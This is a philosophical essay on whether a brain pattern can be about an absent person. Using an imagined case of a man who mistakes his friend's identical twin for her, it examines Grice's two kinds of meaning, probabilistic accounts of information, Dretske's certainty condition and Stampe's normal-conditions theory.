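# Natural and Non-Natural Meaning: Can a Neural Pattern Be About an Absent Object, and Can Causal Chains Alone Give It Meaning?

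## What it is for a state to be about something

In philosophy, intentionality, or aboutness, is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not themselves about anything. These examples come from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), whose rough list of things with aboutness also includes fears, hallucinations, headlines, charts and computer programs. The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and has no special tie to intending. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that an intention is about something in the same way as a belief or a judgement is.

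The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the medieval term back into use in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have aboutness. If Brentano was right, nothing that happens in a brain is about anything merely as a physical event. Speaks reports that most recent theorists think aboutness must have an explanation in other terms. They then need to explain how one physical thing could be about another, even one that is far away, long gone or never existed. An obvious candidate is a history of cause and effect between the two, but it is unclear whether such a history is enough.

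### Ben, Anna and pattern P

Ben has a friend called Anna. When he sees her, a pattern of brain activity, P, usually occurs, in which particular nerve cells fire at particular rates and in a particular order. P also occurs when Ben recalls Anna while she is abroad, and when he passes her identical twin, Clara, in the street and mistakes her for Anna. It occurs again when Ben is in hospital, with neither sister in the building, and an electrode stimulates part of his brain. The case is imaginary, and a real brain may well not have a single distinct pattern for each friend. Assuming one here keeps the philosophical question separate from the biological one.

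A physiologist could describe P in full without mentioning Anna. P is located in Ben's skull, lasts a fraction of a second and uses a little energy. Anna has properties that P lacks, such as having a job. If P stands for Anna, then P is a representation, and it is important to distinguish the physical pattern from what it represents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* describes a representation's content as "the way it represents the world as being". It calls the term deliberately vague, a rough synonym of "meaning". Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, say more precisely that the content of a belief determines what would make it true, and the content of a desire determines what would fulfil it. Therefore, Ben's belief that Anna is at the door and his hope that she is at the door have the same content, although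 they are different states and lead him to do different things. Different kinds of physical things can also have the same content. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of the thought that the sun is bright, which shares its content with an English sentence, a French one and perhaps a painting.

Content also differs from the object. The name "Zeus" refers to no one, yet it differs from a meaningless scribble. Speaks suggests that this is because the name has a content that doesn't pick anything out, an explanation many philosophers would accept.

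By itself, P resembles a name more than a sentence, and a name is neither true nor false. Mistakes arise when P is part of something larger, such as a judgment. When Ben looks at Clara and judges that she is Anna, he is wrong. When he remembers Anna in bed that night, P occurs again, but he makes no mistake. Calling P mistaken is shorthand for the first kind of case. P can therefore be about an absent object without any error. Morgan and Piccinini give the example of the belief that Elvis is dead, which is true even though it is about someone who no longer exists.

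### Why aboutness looks unlike other relations

Ben can sit next to Anna only if she is there, but he can think about her when she is in another country, or after her death. He could think about her even if she were an imaginary friend from his childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the contrast with Cleopatra, who cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, while a reader can love the fictional Anna Karenina. In an appendix of 1911, Brentano observed that if one thing is larger than another, or causes another, both must exist, whereas thinking of something requires only that the thinker exist. He wondered whether aboutness was a relation at all or only something like one. Because he counted causation among the relations that require both things to exist, his remark bears on any attempt to explain aboutness in terms of causes.

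Dennett and Haugeland point out another oddity, which is that what someone believes about a person depends on how he identifies that person. Suppose that Anna wrote the anonymous letter that got Ben fired, and Ben doesn't know it. If he is sitting next to Anna, he is sitting next to the person who wrote the letter, whatever he thinks. But if he believes that Anna is loyal, it doesn't follow that he believes the person who wrote the letter is loyal.

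They also argue that a belief cannot change its object and remain the same belief. A chair would be the same chair with nobody on it, but a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house. This may not hold for P, considered purely as a pattern of firing. Had Ben grown up with Clara and never met Anna, the same pattern might have come to stand for Clara. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, goes further, holding that mental states in general do not have their contents essentially, so a state of the same kind could have had another content or none. She also denies that treating a state as a representation requires any special relation between the state and its object. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, set out three views: that thoughts relate people to ordinary objects and facts, that they relate people to abstract contents,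 and that content is an aspect of the thinker's own state and involves no relation. So "P is about Anna" for now describes what needs explaining, without assuming a relation between P and Anna.

The notion of aboutness is hard to give up because it seems to help explain what people do. Morgan and Piccinini give the case of Suzy, who went to Graceland because she wanted to meet Elvis. Similarly, Ben waves at Clara in the street because he mistakes her for Anna. The nerve cells that move his arm are all inside his body, and Anna is nowhere near, but an explanation that left her out would miss why he waved at this stranger and not the next one. Aboutness is puzzling largely because it looks like a feature of the natural world with effects of its own, yet it also seems to involve things that are not there to have effects.

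### Original and derived content

People have given stop signs the meaning that drivers must stop. If a country passed a law making red octagons mark parking spaces, its stop signs would change in meaning without changing physically. Content that a thing gets from its users or interpreters in this way is called derived content.

Thoughts, unlike conventional signs, do not seem to get their meaning from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that people could think about how to get across a junction before any society had settled on a sign for it. Similarly, Ben's memory of Anna is about Anna without anyone having agreed that it should be, and no agreement could make it a memory of someone else. A state has original content if its content does not derive from the aboutness of anything else.

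On a common view, all derived content comes from the original content of thoughts. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because they form a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and wish to communicate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories mentions two decent reasons to put thought before language: thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication, and infants appear to represent quite a lot before they speak or understand a word. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that street signs and sentences get their content from thoughts, but adds that even if language had come first and thoughts had derived their content from it, something would still have original content, namely language.

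Ryder concludes that some representations seem to have original content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Someone who reads a thermometer narrows down what the column of alcohol stands for by having thoughts about temperature. If those thoughts needed a reader too, that reader's thoughts would need another reader, and so on without end. Dennett disputes that any content is original in this sense.

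A neuroscientist who recorded Ben's brain might write "Anna" on her chart beside every occurrence of P. Her label has derived content, and it lets her use P as a sign of Anna, much as a driver uses a sign at a junction. But the label doesn't establish whether P was about Anna before she wrote it, which is the question that matters here.

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Its activations are the values those units take while it processes an input, such as a photograph of Anna or a sentence with her name in it. If a pattern of activations regularly occurs with such inputs, a researcher can label that pattern "Anna" as well, and the same question arises of whether the pattern is about her in its own right or only because the researcher labeled it that way.

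### Four tests for an answer

Most people who heard Ben's story would say that P is about Anna and that he got it wrong when he met Clara. Ryder thinks such verdicts should count for a lot, though not for everything, and compares them with our judgements about water. We have no perfect definition of water, but if a chemist's theory implied that none of the stuff we call water was water, and she had no convincing explanation of how we had all gone wrong, we would suspect her of changing the subject. A theory of content that made people radically wrong about most of their own thoughts, or about most of other people's, would deserve the same suspicion. If we trust the ordinary verdict that much, Ben's case yields four tests, which concern error, absence, the choice of the right object and the ban on assuming meaning.

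Any account has to leave room for error. If P were about whatever sets it off at the moment, then P would be about Clara when Clara walked past, and the account would wrongly imply that Ben had represented her correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers go further and treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing. This is one reason a thought seems unlike smoke, which in Paul Grice's "natural" sense of meaning means fire only if there is a fire.

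The account must also allow for absent objects. P has to keep its content when Anna is abroad and nothing from her reaches Ben's eyes or ears, and a full theory must cover thoughts about things that never existed. This requirement is in tension with the requirement that the account allow for error. A theory that counted every occurrence of P without Anna as a mistake would be right about Ben's meeting with Clara but wrong about his memories, since Anna is absent in both cases and he is mistaken only when he meets Clara.

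A theory of meaning must also pick out the right object from the many things that cause P. Clara causes it, and so does the electrode. A colleague's question, "Who was your best friend at school?", might cause it too. Even when Anna stands in front of Ben in broad daylight, she is not the only cause: light bounces off her face, an image forms on his retina, and signals travel up the optic nerve before P occurs. The theory has to explain why P means Anna rather than Anna-or-Clara or a certain sort of image on the retina. If P meant Anna-or-Clara, Ben would have made no mistake in the street, so a theory that cannot pick out the object cannot account for the error either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories tests a series of theories on similar cases, with dogs in place of Anna and foxes in place of Clara. Shea's *Naturalising Representational Content* distinguishes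 this task from that of explaining what makes something a representation in the first place. A theorist might have good grounds for thinking that P represents something but no way to tell whether it represents Anna or the image of her on Ben's retina.

Finally, the explanation must not assume the meaning it sets out to explain. "P is about Anna because Ben uses it to think about Anna" may be true, but it explains one case of aboutness by another. A subtler explanation might be that P is about whatever causes it when Ben identifies people correctly. But to identify those occasions, we must already know whom P represents. Ryder describes moves of this kind as taking a peek at the content in advance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Speaks quotes, expressed the idea behind this test when he said that if aboutness is real, "it must really be something else", meaning something that physics or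 biology could describe without the word "about". A follower of Brentano would reject the demand as impossible to meet.

Those who accept this last test have found it the hardest to meet together with the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories, attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes repeatedly risk presupposing meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on any theory that avoids this problem.

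## Grice's two kinds of meaning

The verb "means" works differently in "Smoke means fire" and "The word 'fire' means fire." In *Meaning*, the British philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished these two kinds of meaning and tried to explain what makes the second possible. If P, the pattern in Ben's brain, had either kind of meaning, Grice's account of that kind might explain how P can be about Anna.

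### Five tests

Grice starts with everyday English sentences such as "Those spots mean measles" and "The recent budget means that we shall have a hard year". He contrasts these with a sentence about a bus conductor's signal, in which three rings of the bell mean that the bus is full. He then finds five differences in what a speaker can go on to say.

One difference is that "x means that p" entails p in the case of the spots but not in the case of the bell. A doctor who says "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" contradicts herself. A passenger can say that the three rings mean that the bus is full and then add that the conductor has made a mistake and the bus isn't full.

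Another difference is that the phrase "what is meant by" fits only non-natural meaning. A passenger can say that what is meant by the rings of a bus's bell is that the bus is full, but a doctor cannot say that what is meant by a boy's spots is that he has measles.

Another difference is that if the rings mean that the bus is full, then the conductor meant that by them, or at least should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

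The two kinds of meaning also differ in whether we can put what is meant in quotation marks. The rings mean "the bus is full", much as a foreign phrase might, but the spots do not mean "he has measles" in that way.

Finally, Grice tries putting "the fact that" at the front of each sentence. "The fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" means roughly the same as the original sentence about the spots. The same change to the sentence about the bell produces a claim that may well be true, but it is about what the ringing is evidence for rather than what the rings mean. The ringing is evidence about the passengers only if the conductor is competent.

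The spots and the budget have natural meaning, and the rings have what Grice calls non-natural meaning. He preferred these labels to the older contrast between natural and conventional signs because some gestures have non-natural meaning without being conventional, and a budget can mean a hard year without being a sign of one. He did not claim that every use of "mean" fits neatly into one of the two kinds.

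### The tests applied to P

Most of the tests need a "that" clause, and P by itself is more like a name. The example here is therefore an occasion when Ben judges that Anna is in front of him, and for now P includes whatever else in his brain makes up that judgement.

Suppose the woman in front of Ben is Clara. A friend might explain his wave by saying that P meant that Anna was there, although she wasn't. But if a neuroscientist who uses P to detect Anna has said that P means that Anna is in the room, she has to take it back when the woman turns out to be Clara. Both uses of "means" are good English, so we have to choose one before we can apply the test of truth to P. A theory of content needs the friend's use, because only that use allows for Ben's error. In that use, P can mean something false, as the bell can.

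P is like the spots, however, on the tests about "what is meant by" and about a person. Hardly anyone would ask what was meant by a burst of firing in Ben's head, and Ben did not mean anything by it. He has never heard of P, and he cannot produce it to tell somebody something, the way the conductor rings the bell.

The test with quotation marks gives no clear answer. The neuroscientist's chart has "Anna" written beside each occurrence of P, and a philosopher who thinks brains use an inner language might accept this as a translation. But a dog can recognise Anna too, and it is hard to see why a pattern in the dog's brain should mean "Anna" rather than "the person who brings biscuits" or some other phrase.

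P is again like the bell when we add "the fact that". When the electrode was stimulating Ben's brain in hospital, the fact that P occurred meant that the current was on. It did not mean that Anna was nearby, but P was still about Anna.

The results are mixed because some tests concern whether a sign can be wrong and others concern whether anyone uses it. The bell can be wrong and has a user, and neither is true of the spots. P can be wrong but has no user. These results are only evidence about the English verb "mean", which people seldom apply to nerve cells, so it would be rash to conclude much from one or two odd-sounding sentences. Grice's definition of non-natural meaning is a better guide to whether P could have it.

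### Why a tendency to cause beliefs is not enough

Before giving his own definition, Grice rejects a causal one, which he takes in simplified form from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944). On this account, a sign has non-natural meaning if it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to make speakers produce the sign. Stevenson added that these tendencies must depend on an elaborate process of conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication.

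Many things have such tendencies without meaning anything in this sense. Men tend to put on a tail coat when they believe they are about to go to a dance, and people who see a man doing so tend to conclude that he is going to one. Grice thinks it obvious that putting on the coat does not mean, non-naturally, that the man is going to a dance. Stevenson's added condition doesn't help. The coat meets the condition if it requires only that people have learned to connect coats and dances. Requiring that people use the coat in communication would exclude it, but only by assuming the notion that the theory was supposed to explain.

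A second example, from language, shows the same weakness. Telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe that Jones is tall, but "athlete" does not mean a tall person. Stevenson replied that a rule of language permits us to speak of athletes who are not tall. Grice argues that the rule must permit this because "an athlete who is not tall" makes sense, not because the phrase is grammatical or polite. The theory therefore relies on meaning again.

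Grice also objects that a theory of tendencies covers only what a sign means in general. It doesn't cover cases where a speaker means something unusual by a familiar word on a particular occasion. He is sympathetic to the stronger view that what people mean on particular occasions explains what signs mean in general, though he knows this is controversial.

None of this refutes a causal theory of thought, because Stevenson's theory was about signs that pass between people, and no audience ever sees P. But a problem like the one in the athlete example arises for Ben too. P may tend to make him think of the school where he and Anna met, yet P is not about the school. A theory based only on what P tends to cause, or what tends to cause P, needs a way to rule out the school without already assuming what P is about. Grice suspected, but did not prove in general, that any theory of the "causal-tendency"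 type would either run into such difficulties or stop being a theory of that type.

### Showing, telling and giving a reason

Grice reaches his definition through a series of failed attempts. The simplest is that a person means something by an act if he does it in order to make someone believe something. Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. He hopes to cause a belief, but he has not told the detective anything. His plan works only if the detective doesn't realise that anyone wants him to suspect B. So Grice adds that the person must intend his audience to recognise this intention.

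That is still too weak, because people can be open about what they want someone to believe without saying it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, wanting her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, and a father leaves out the china that his daughter has broken for his wife to find. Grice does not count any of these as non-natural meaning. Herod intends Salome's reason for believing that John is dead to be the head she can see, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains, so his intention is not her reason.

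Grice shows what is missing by comparing a photograph with a drawing. In one case he shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other he draws the same scene and shows Mr X the drawing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks the person who drew it is trying to inform him and isn't just doodling. Grice therefore says that he meant something by the drawing but not by the photograph. Roughly, someone means something by an action if he intends it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention.

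The encyclopedia entry gives a more everyday example. A driver flashes her lights at you at night, and you conclude that she wants you to believe your lights are off. She would hardly want that unless they were off, so you come to believe it. Her wanting you to believe it is part of your reason for believing it.

Orders work in a similar way. Grice imagines getting rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The throw does not mean "go away", because it would work whether or not the visitor recognised its purpose. Pointing to the door would mean "go away". The same difference holds between a policeman who stops a car by standing in the road and one who stops it by waving.

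Grice then adds a condition that bears directly on brains. Recognition of the speaker's intention must be, for the audience, "a reason and not merely a cause". Suppose Grice tells a man that he wants him to blush at a special grunt, and the man then blushes whenever he recognises the grunt and the intention behind it. Recognising the intention produces the intended effect, as the definition requires, but Grice doubts that the grunt means anything, because the man has no control over his blushing.

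P does not seem to fit this definition, even if we treat one part of Ben's brain as the speaker and another as the audience. P causes cells elsewhere to respond, and in the end his arm goes up. Their response is much more like the blush than like the driver's checking his lights, because nothing suggests that a cell recognises an intention or accepts a reason. Ben can do both, but he is not P's audience, since he never observes P.

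Philosophers have found many counterexamples to the definition. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rachel asks for the name of an acquaintance who is approaching, and Roger says "Rose". He knows that hearing the name will jog Rachel's memory, so he doesn't intend her to believe that the name is Rose because he wants her to. In 1968 Grice changed the intended effect of a statement, so that the hearer need only come to think that the speaker believes it. The American philosopher Stephen Schiffer went further and dropped the requirement that recognizing the speaker's intention serve as a reason for the hearer. He required instead that speaker and hearer share knowledge of all the speaker's intentions. A more basic worry is that people usually seem to understand a sentence at once, without reasoning about anyone's intentions. These disputes matter a good deal for the theory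 of communication but make little difference to P, since the rival definitions also start from people who already have beliefs and intentions.

### From a groan to a message

In *Meaning revisited*, Grice (1982) imagined how one of his two kinds of meaning might develop from the other. His starting point, quoted in Bonard's (2021) *Meaning and Emotion*, is "the initial natural case", in which a creature does something without choosing to, and its doing so means that it is in pain. A groan, for example, passes the tests for natural meaning. If the creature is not in pain, the groan did not mean that it was.

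Grice next supposes that the creature produces the behaviour voluntarily. A deliberate groan might be a simple fake, like the handkerchief, and work only as long as nobody sees through it. But suppose a companion recognises that the groan is deliberate, and the groaner wants the companion to recognise this. The groan is then no longer direct evidence of pain, because the creature can groan whenever it likes. If the companion still concludes that the groaner is in pain, it must be relying on something else, such as the groaner's evident wish to be believed and its record of honesty. A raised paw would then do as well as a groan, provided the companion could work out what it was for.

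In his 1957 article, Grice compared spontaneous and deliberate frowns. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate frown can also make an onlooker believe that the person frowning is displeased, but only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure.

This is an attractive account of how communication could have begun, and it requires no prior agreement about what sounds mean. But it doesn't show how meaning arose in a world without any, because from the second step onwards the creature wants its companion to believe that it is in pain, and that want is already about the companion and about pain. The story explains how a groan could come to mean something much as the three rings on the bell do, but it assumes creatures with minds. The question about P is how there could be such creatures in the first place.

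### Does natural meaning guarantee truth?

Natural meaning may seem a better place to look because it needs no minds, but it appears to leave no room for error. In *Information without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) deny that natural signs have to be right. They point out that mumps occasionally produces spots, smoke machines produce smoke, and children ring doorbells and run away.

A defender of Grice can reply that if the boy had mumps, his spots never meant measles, and the doctor was wrong to think they did. This is consistent, but it has the odd result that two boys could have exactly the same rash, with the same effect on every doctor who saw it, and only one boy's spots would mean measles.

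Scarantino and Piccinini think this notion too strict for a science of behaviour. Animals survive by responding to signs that are reliable but not perfect, such as a noise that usually comes from a predator. They propose that a sign carries natural information about a condition if the condition is more probable given the sign than without it. In symbols, with G for the condition and F for the sign:

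P(G | F) > P(G | not-F)

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that 1% of children have measles, and that spots appear on 90% of the children who have it and on 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 children, the numbers are:

| | Spots | No spots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No measles | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

About 31% of the children with spots have measles (90 of 288), compared with about 0.1% of those without spots (10 of 9,712). Spots therefore make the probability of measles much higher, and on this view they carry information about measles even on the 198 children who have spots but not measles.

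This departs from Grice less clearly than the title suggests. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a sign carries the information *that* a child has measles only if the child has measles, but they hold that a sign can carry information *about* the child's having measles even if the child doesn't have it. When a doorbell rings and nobody is there, they say, the ringing carries the information that a visitor is probably at the door. Grice could agree that the ringing means that someone is probably there. That would still be a natural meaning that guarantees its own truth, because it guarantees only that a visitor is probable.

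"Probably" is also the wrong word for the spots in the table, since more than two-thirds of the children who have them do not have measles. In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino separates how much a signal changes a probability from how high the probability ends up. The spots raise the probability of measles from 1% to 31%, which is a large increase but still leaves measles unlikely. He measures the change as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is about 5 bits for the spots and would be about 6.6 bits for a sign that made measles certain.

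His account also makes information relative to background data, so the same rash can differ in its value as evidence. If 20% of children had measles during an epidemic, and the rates of spots were the same as before, a child with spots would have a 92% chance of having the disease.

The main reason for requiring information to be true is its connection to knowledge. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that information is what can give us knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that information can sometimes yield knowledge without always doing so, and that a theory of behaviour also needs this weaker kind, which need not be true. That seems right, and the two notions can coexist, but the weaker one doesn't supply what P needs.

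A sign is not mistaken just because it raises the probability of something false. The 198 children who have spots but not measles are the reason that spots raise the probability of measles to only 31%. If a doctor diagnoses measles in one of these children, the mistake is in her diagnosis, not in the spots. But when Ben judges that Clara is Anna, his judgement is itself wrong, whatever anyone else concludes from it.

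Probabilities don't pick out Anna as what P is about either. P makes it more likely that Anna is nearby, but it also makes it more likely that Clara is, or that someone has switched on an electrode. Suppose that Clara moves in next door and Ben, who still doesn't know that Anna has a twin, waves to her every morning. P might soon be better evidence of Clara than of Anna. Yet Ben would still be mistaking Clara for Anna on the first morning, and surely for some time afterwards.

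### Why neither kind fits P

When Ben waves at Clara, P is part of a mistake, and Grice's natural meaning does not allow for mistakes. P also has no speaker or audience, so it doesn't meet his definition of non-natural meaning either. Grice discusses traffic lights as a hard case, but even they seem to him to involve a reference to somebody's intentions. The neuroscientist could use P as a code word for Anna, but her intentions would give it only derived content.

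Some researchers who study communication think two kinds of meaning are too few. *Communicative signs meaning naturally* (2010) argues that the two kinds cannot cover every case if we sort signs both by whether they guarantee truth and by whether they belong to communication. *Natural pragmatics and natural codes* points to natural signs that people show deliberately, and to natural behaviours whose function is to signal. Bonard thinks natural meaning is too strict for emotional signs, in which he includes blushes and the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The philosopher Mitchell Green has proposed a third kind, organic meaning, for such cases, but Włodarczyk replies in *Limitations of Non-Gricean Approaches to the Evolution of Human Communicative Abilities* that it is only a special case of natural meaning. Unlike P, however, alarm calls and blushes are audible or visible to other creatures.

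Another reason P cannot get its meaning from speakers is that the explanation would be circular. According to Grice's definition, the three rings mean that the bus is full because the conductor intends someone to believe that the bus is full. That intention is about the bus. If the conductor's intentions consist of patterns of activity in his brain, those patterns must already be about things before he can mean anything by ringing a bell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism about language, which is that the definition relies on the idea of someone's meaning that p, where p is a proposition, without explaining what propositions are. It adds that the definition can still clarify how speaking and intending are connected, for anyone who isn't trying to reduce meaning to something else. That is fair to Grice, who was analysing what people do when they tell each other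 things and wasn't trying to explain brains.

Some later writers use Grice's term "non-natural" more broadly. Scarantino and Piccinini use "non-natural information" to mean representation in general, which can be false and need not come from a convention. If P represents Anna at all, it carries non-natural information in their sense. But they are clear that this label doesn't explain how P represents her. Non-natural information in their sense presupposes content, so it needs an explanation in natural terms as much as content does.

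Many theorists therefore look for a kind of meaning that Grice's article does not describe, one that can be false, as the conductor's signal can, but does not depend on anyone's meaning anything by it. Someone who agrees with Dennett that no content is original will think the search misguided. Others think it worth trying because we ordinarily judge that Ben got it wrong, even without an interpreter. Grice allowed for such a theory, noting that his distinction does not prevent anyone from explaining non-natural meaning in terms of some natural sense of the word. Scarantino and Piccinini would like a theory of how organisms produce, partly from natural information, signals that can be false. Some critics of Grice take other approaches, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sketches one based on the functions of expressions and another based on social norms.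 A theory that works for P has to identify something other than a person's opinion that makes P's occurrence in front of Clara a mistake. Probabilities can show at most that such occurrences are uncommon, and they may stop being uncommon once Clara has moved in next door.

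## Being caused by a thing and meaning it

A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other. The philosopher Dennis Stampe drew attention to such cases in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twins called Judy and Trudy. A photograph is of Judy because Judy, not Trudy, played the right part in producing it. It is still of Judy even if it came out so badly that it hardly looks like her.

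Resemblance could not make P about Anna either, because if P resembled her, it would resemble Clara just as much. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) adds that resemblance is symmetric, unlike representation. A portrait may represent its sitter, but she does not represent the portrait, even though she resembles it as much as it resembles her. Causation avoids both difficulties. Two tigers may look exactly alike, but only one of them left this set of prints, and the prints did not produce the tiger. Causation also belongs to the natural world if anything does, so a causal theory might explain aboutness without assuming it.

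### The simplest causal theory

The simplest theory of this kind is that P means whatever causes it. That works when Anna stops to talk to Ben in broad daylight, but P has other causes too.

If P means whatever causes it on each occasion, it means Clara when she walks past. If it has one fixed meaning that covers all its causes, it means Anna-or-Clara. Either way, Ben made no mistake in the street. Philosophers call the task of ruling out Anna-or-Clara the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

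The theory also makes an electric current part of the meaning of P, because of the electrode in the hospital, though Ben certainly wasn't thinking about electricity. A dose of LSD or a brain tumour might cause the same problem.

When a colleague's question makes Ben think of Anna, P should be about her, not the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that thinking of the right answer to such a question involves no false belief. The disjunction problem is therefore wider than the problem of explaining error, although the two often appear together.

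The theory also gives no reason to say that P is about Anna rather than the image of her on Ben's retina, which causes P too. This is called the distality problem because the theory has to explain why P is about the distant object and not something nearer.

Fodor traces the problem of error to the nature of causation. A thing has to be there to cause a judgement, so if the cause of a judgement is also what would make it true, the judgement is true whenever it occurs. Fodor still thinks causal theories are the best hope for explaining representation. Later versions of these theories try to separate the causes that give P its meaning from those that merely trigger it.

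### Dretske's demand for certainty

One way to be more selective is to count only what P reliably indicates. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises a theory that he had published two years earlier. A signal carries the information that something is the case if the signal makes it certain and it would not have been certain otherwise. In symbols, r is the signal, k is what the receiver already knows, and Pr(s is F | r and k) is the probability that a thing s has a property F, given both:

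Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1, and Pr(s is F | k) < 1

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty. The connection must also be lawful. If two rooms happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one of them carries no information about the other, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature there.

Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is both, because the probability of both might be less than 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If B is 0.91 probable given C, and A is 0.91 probable given B, then A may be only about 0.83 probable given C, even though each link meets the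 threshold. Finally, no threshold below 1 would preserve the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

To see what the condition implies for Ben, suppose that he looks at someone in the street 1,000 times, and that he sees Anna on 100 of those occasions and Clara on another 100. P occurs 95% of the times he sees Anna and 20% of the times he sees Clara, and nothing else causes it.

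| Person Ben sees | Occasions | Occasions with P |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 95 |
| Clara | 100 | 20 |
| Someone else | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

Given P, the probability that the person is Anna is about 83% (95 of 115). The probability that the person is Anna or Clara is 100%, compared with 20% without knowing about P. So P carries the information that Anna or Clara is there, but not the information that Anna is there. It also carries vaguer information, for instance that Anna, Clara or the postman is there. As Fodor explains, Dretske builds content out of the most specific information that a state carries. Of the people P might be about, the most specific information it carries is that the person is Anna or Clara.

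Lowering the threshold to 80% would select "Anna" over "Anna or Clara", since 83% is enough and "Anna" is more specific. But if Clara moved next door and Ben then saw her 1,000 times for every 100 times he saw Anna, P would occur 200 times with Clara and 95 times with Anna. Anna's probability given P would fall to about 32%, neither twin would reach 80%, and "Anna or Clara" would be selected again.

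Supposing that Ben never met Clara would not help much either. Fodor reports an argument of Dretske's about XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. In this argument, someone who lives on a planet with both liquids but learned the concept of water from samples of only one has a concept that covers both, because the other liquid would have produced the same response. By this reasoning, P might mean Anna-or-Clara even if Ben had never met Clara, as long as he would have mistaken her for Anna if he had.

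Dretske himself uses an example with twins, arguing that you cannot know that Jimmy is home by seeing him come through the door if it might have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early. That may be right about knowledge, and perhaps Ben doesn't know that he has seen Anna even on the days when he has. But he can still think that he has seen her, and a theory of content has to specify what he thinks.

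A more general worry is that nothing in a brain makes anything else certain. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's book, argues that some errors will persist whatever we do, and questions the demand for a probability of 1. Dretske answers that we always treat some things as fixed when we interpret an instrument's reading. The spring in a gauge could snap, but we ignore that possibility unless we have some reason to take it seriously. Likewise, he sets the chance that a normal adult is hallucinating a whole football match at zero. This fairly describes how people use instruments, and it might let us ignore drugs and electrodes, but it would not let us ignore Clara, whom Ben sees as often as he sees Anna.

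Dretske held that a state like P acquires the function of carrying a certain piece of information while a person is learning, and keeps its content when it later fails to carry that information. He did not equate a belief's content with the information it carries at the time, because a belief can be false and information in his sense cannot. His account therefore relies on functions as well as probability.

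### Normal conditions

Stampe's remedy was to look at what would cause a representation under normal conditions. In his example, a tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump represent twelve years of growth. The tree may not add a ring in a drought year, and the stump will misrepresent its age. If P works in the same way, it is about whatever causes it under normal conditions, and it misrepresents when anything causes it under other conditions.

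The appeal to normal conditions rules out drugs, electrodes, and strangers whom Ben mistakes for Anna in thick fog. But it doesn't rule out a colleague's question or retinal images, which are also present in normal conditions. Clara is a harder problem, because she looks like Anna in perfect light, from three feet away, to a man with excellent eyesight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs in normal conditions may not have a representation of dogs, but only of a wider family that includes both. This is plausible for foxes and dogs. But if it applied to Ben, nobody whose friend had an unknown identical twin could think about that friend in particular, and most people would want a very good reason to accept that.

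One of Fodor's other objections is that it is unclear what counts as normal unless the thing has a purpose. The length of a column of mercury depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but we know that a thermometer is for measuring temperature, so we can treat the pressure as a background condition. The diameter of a coin in Fodor's pocket varies slightly with the temperature of the air and of his body. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one temperature and that the other is a background condition, because the coin isn't for measuring either.

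A theory of this kind must also explain why P means the same thing when conditions are not normal. Suppose wood-boring insects leave marks in a stump that look just like rings. Rings represent years when the weather is normal and there are no insects, but that doesn't show what these marks represent. They might misrepresent the tree's age, correctly represent the damage, or not be tree rings at all. Similarly, someone could accept that P means Anna in good light but claim that it means Anna-or-Clara in bad light. To rule this out, we need a reason to think P keeps its meaning when conditions change, and Fodor argues that giving such a reason amounts to solving the disjunction problem.

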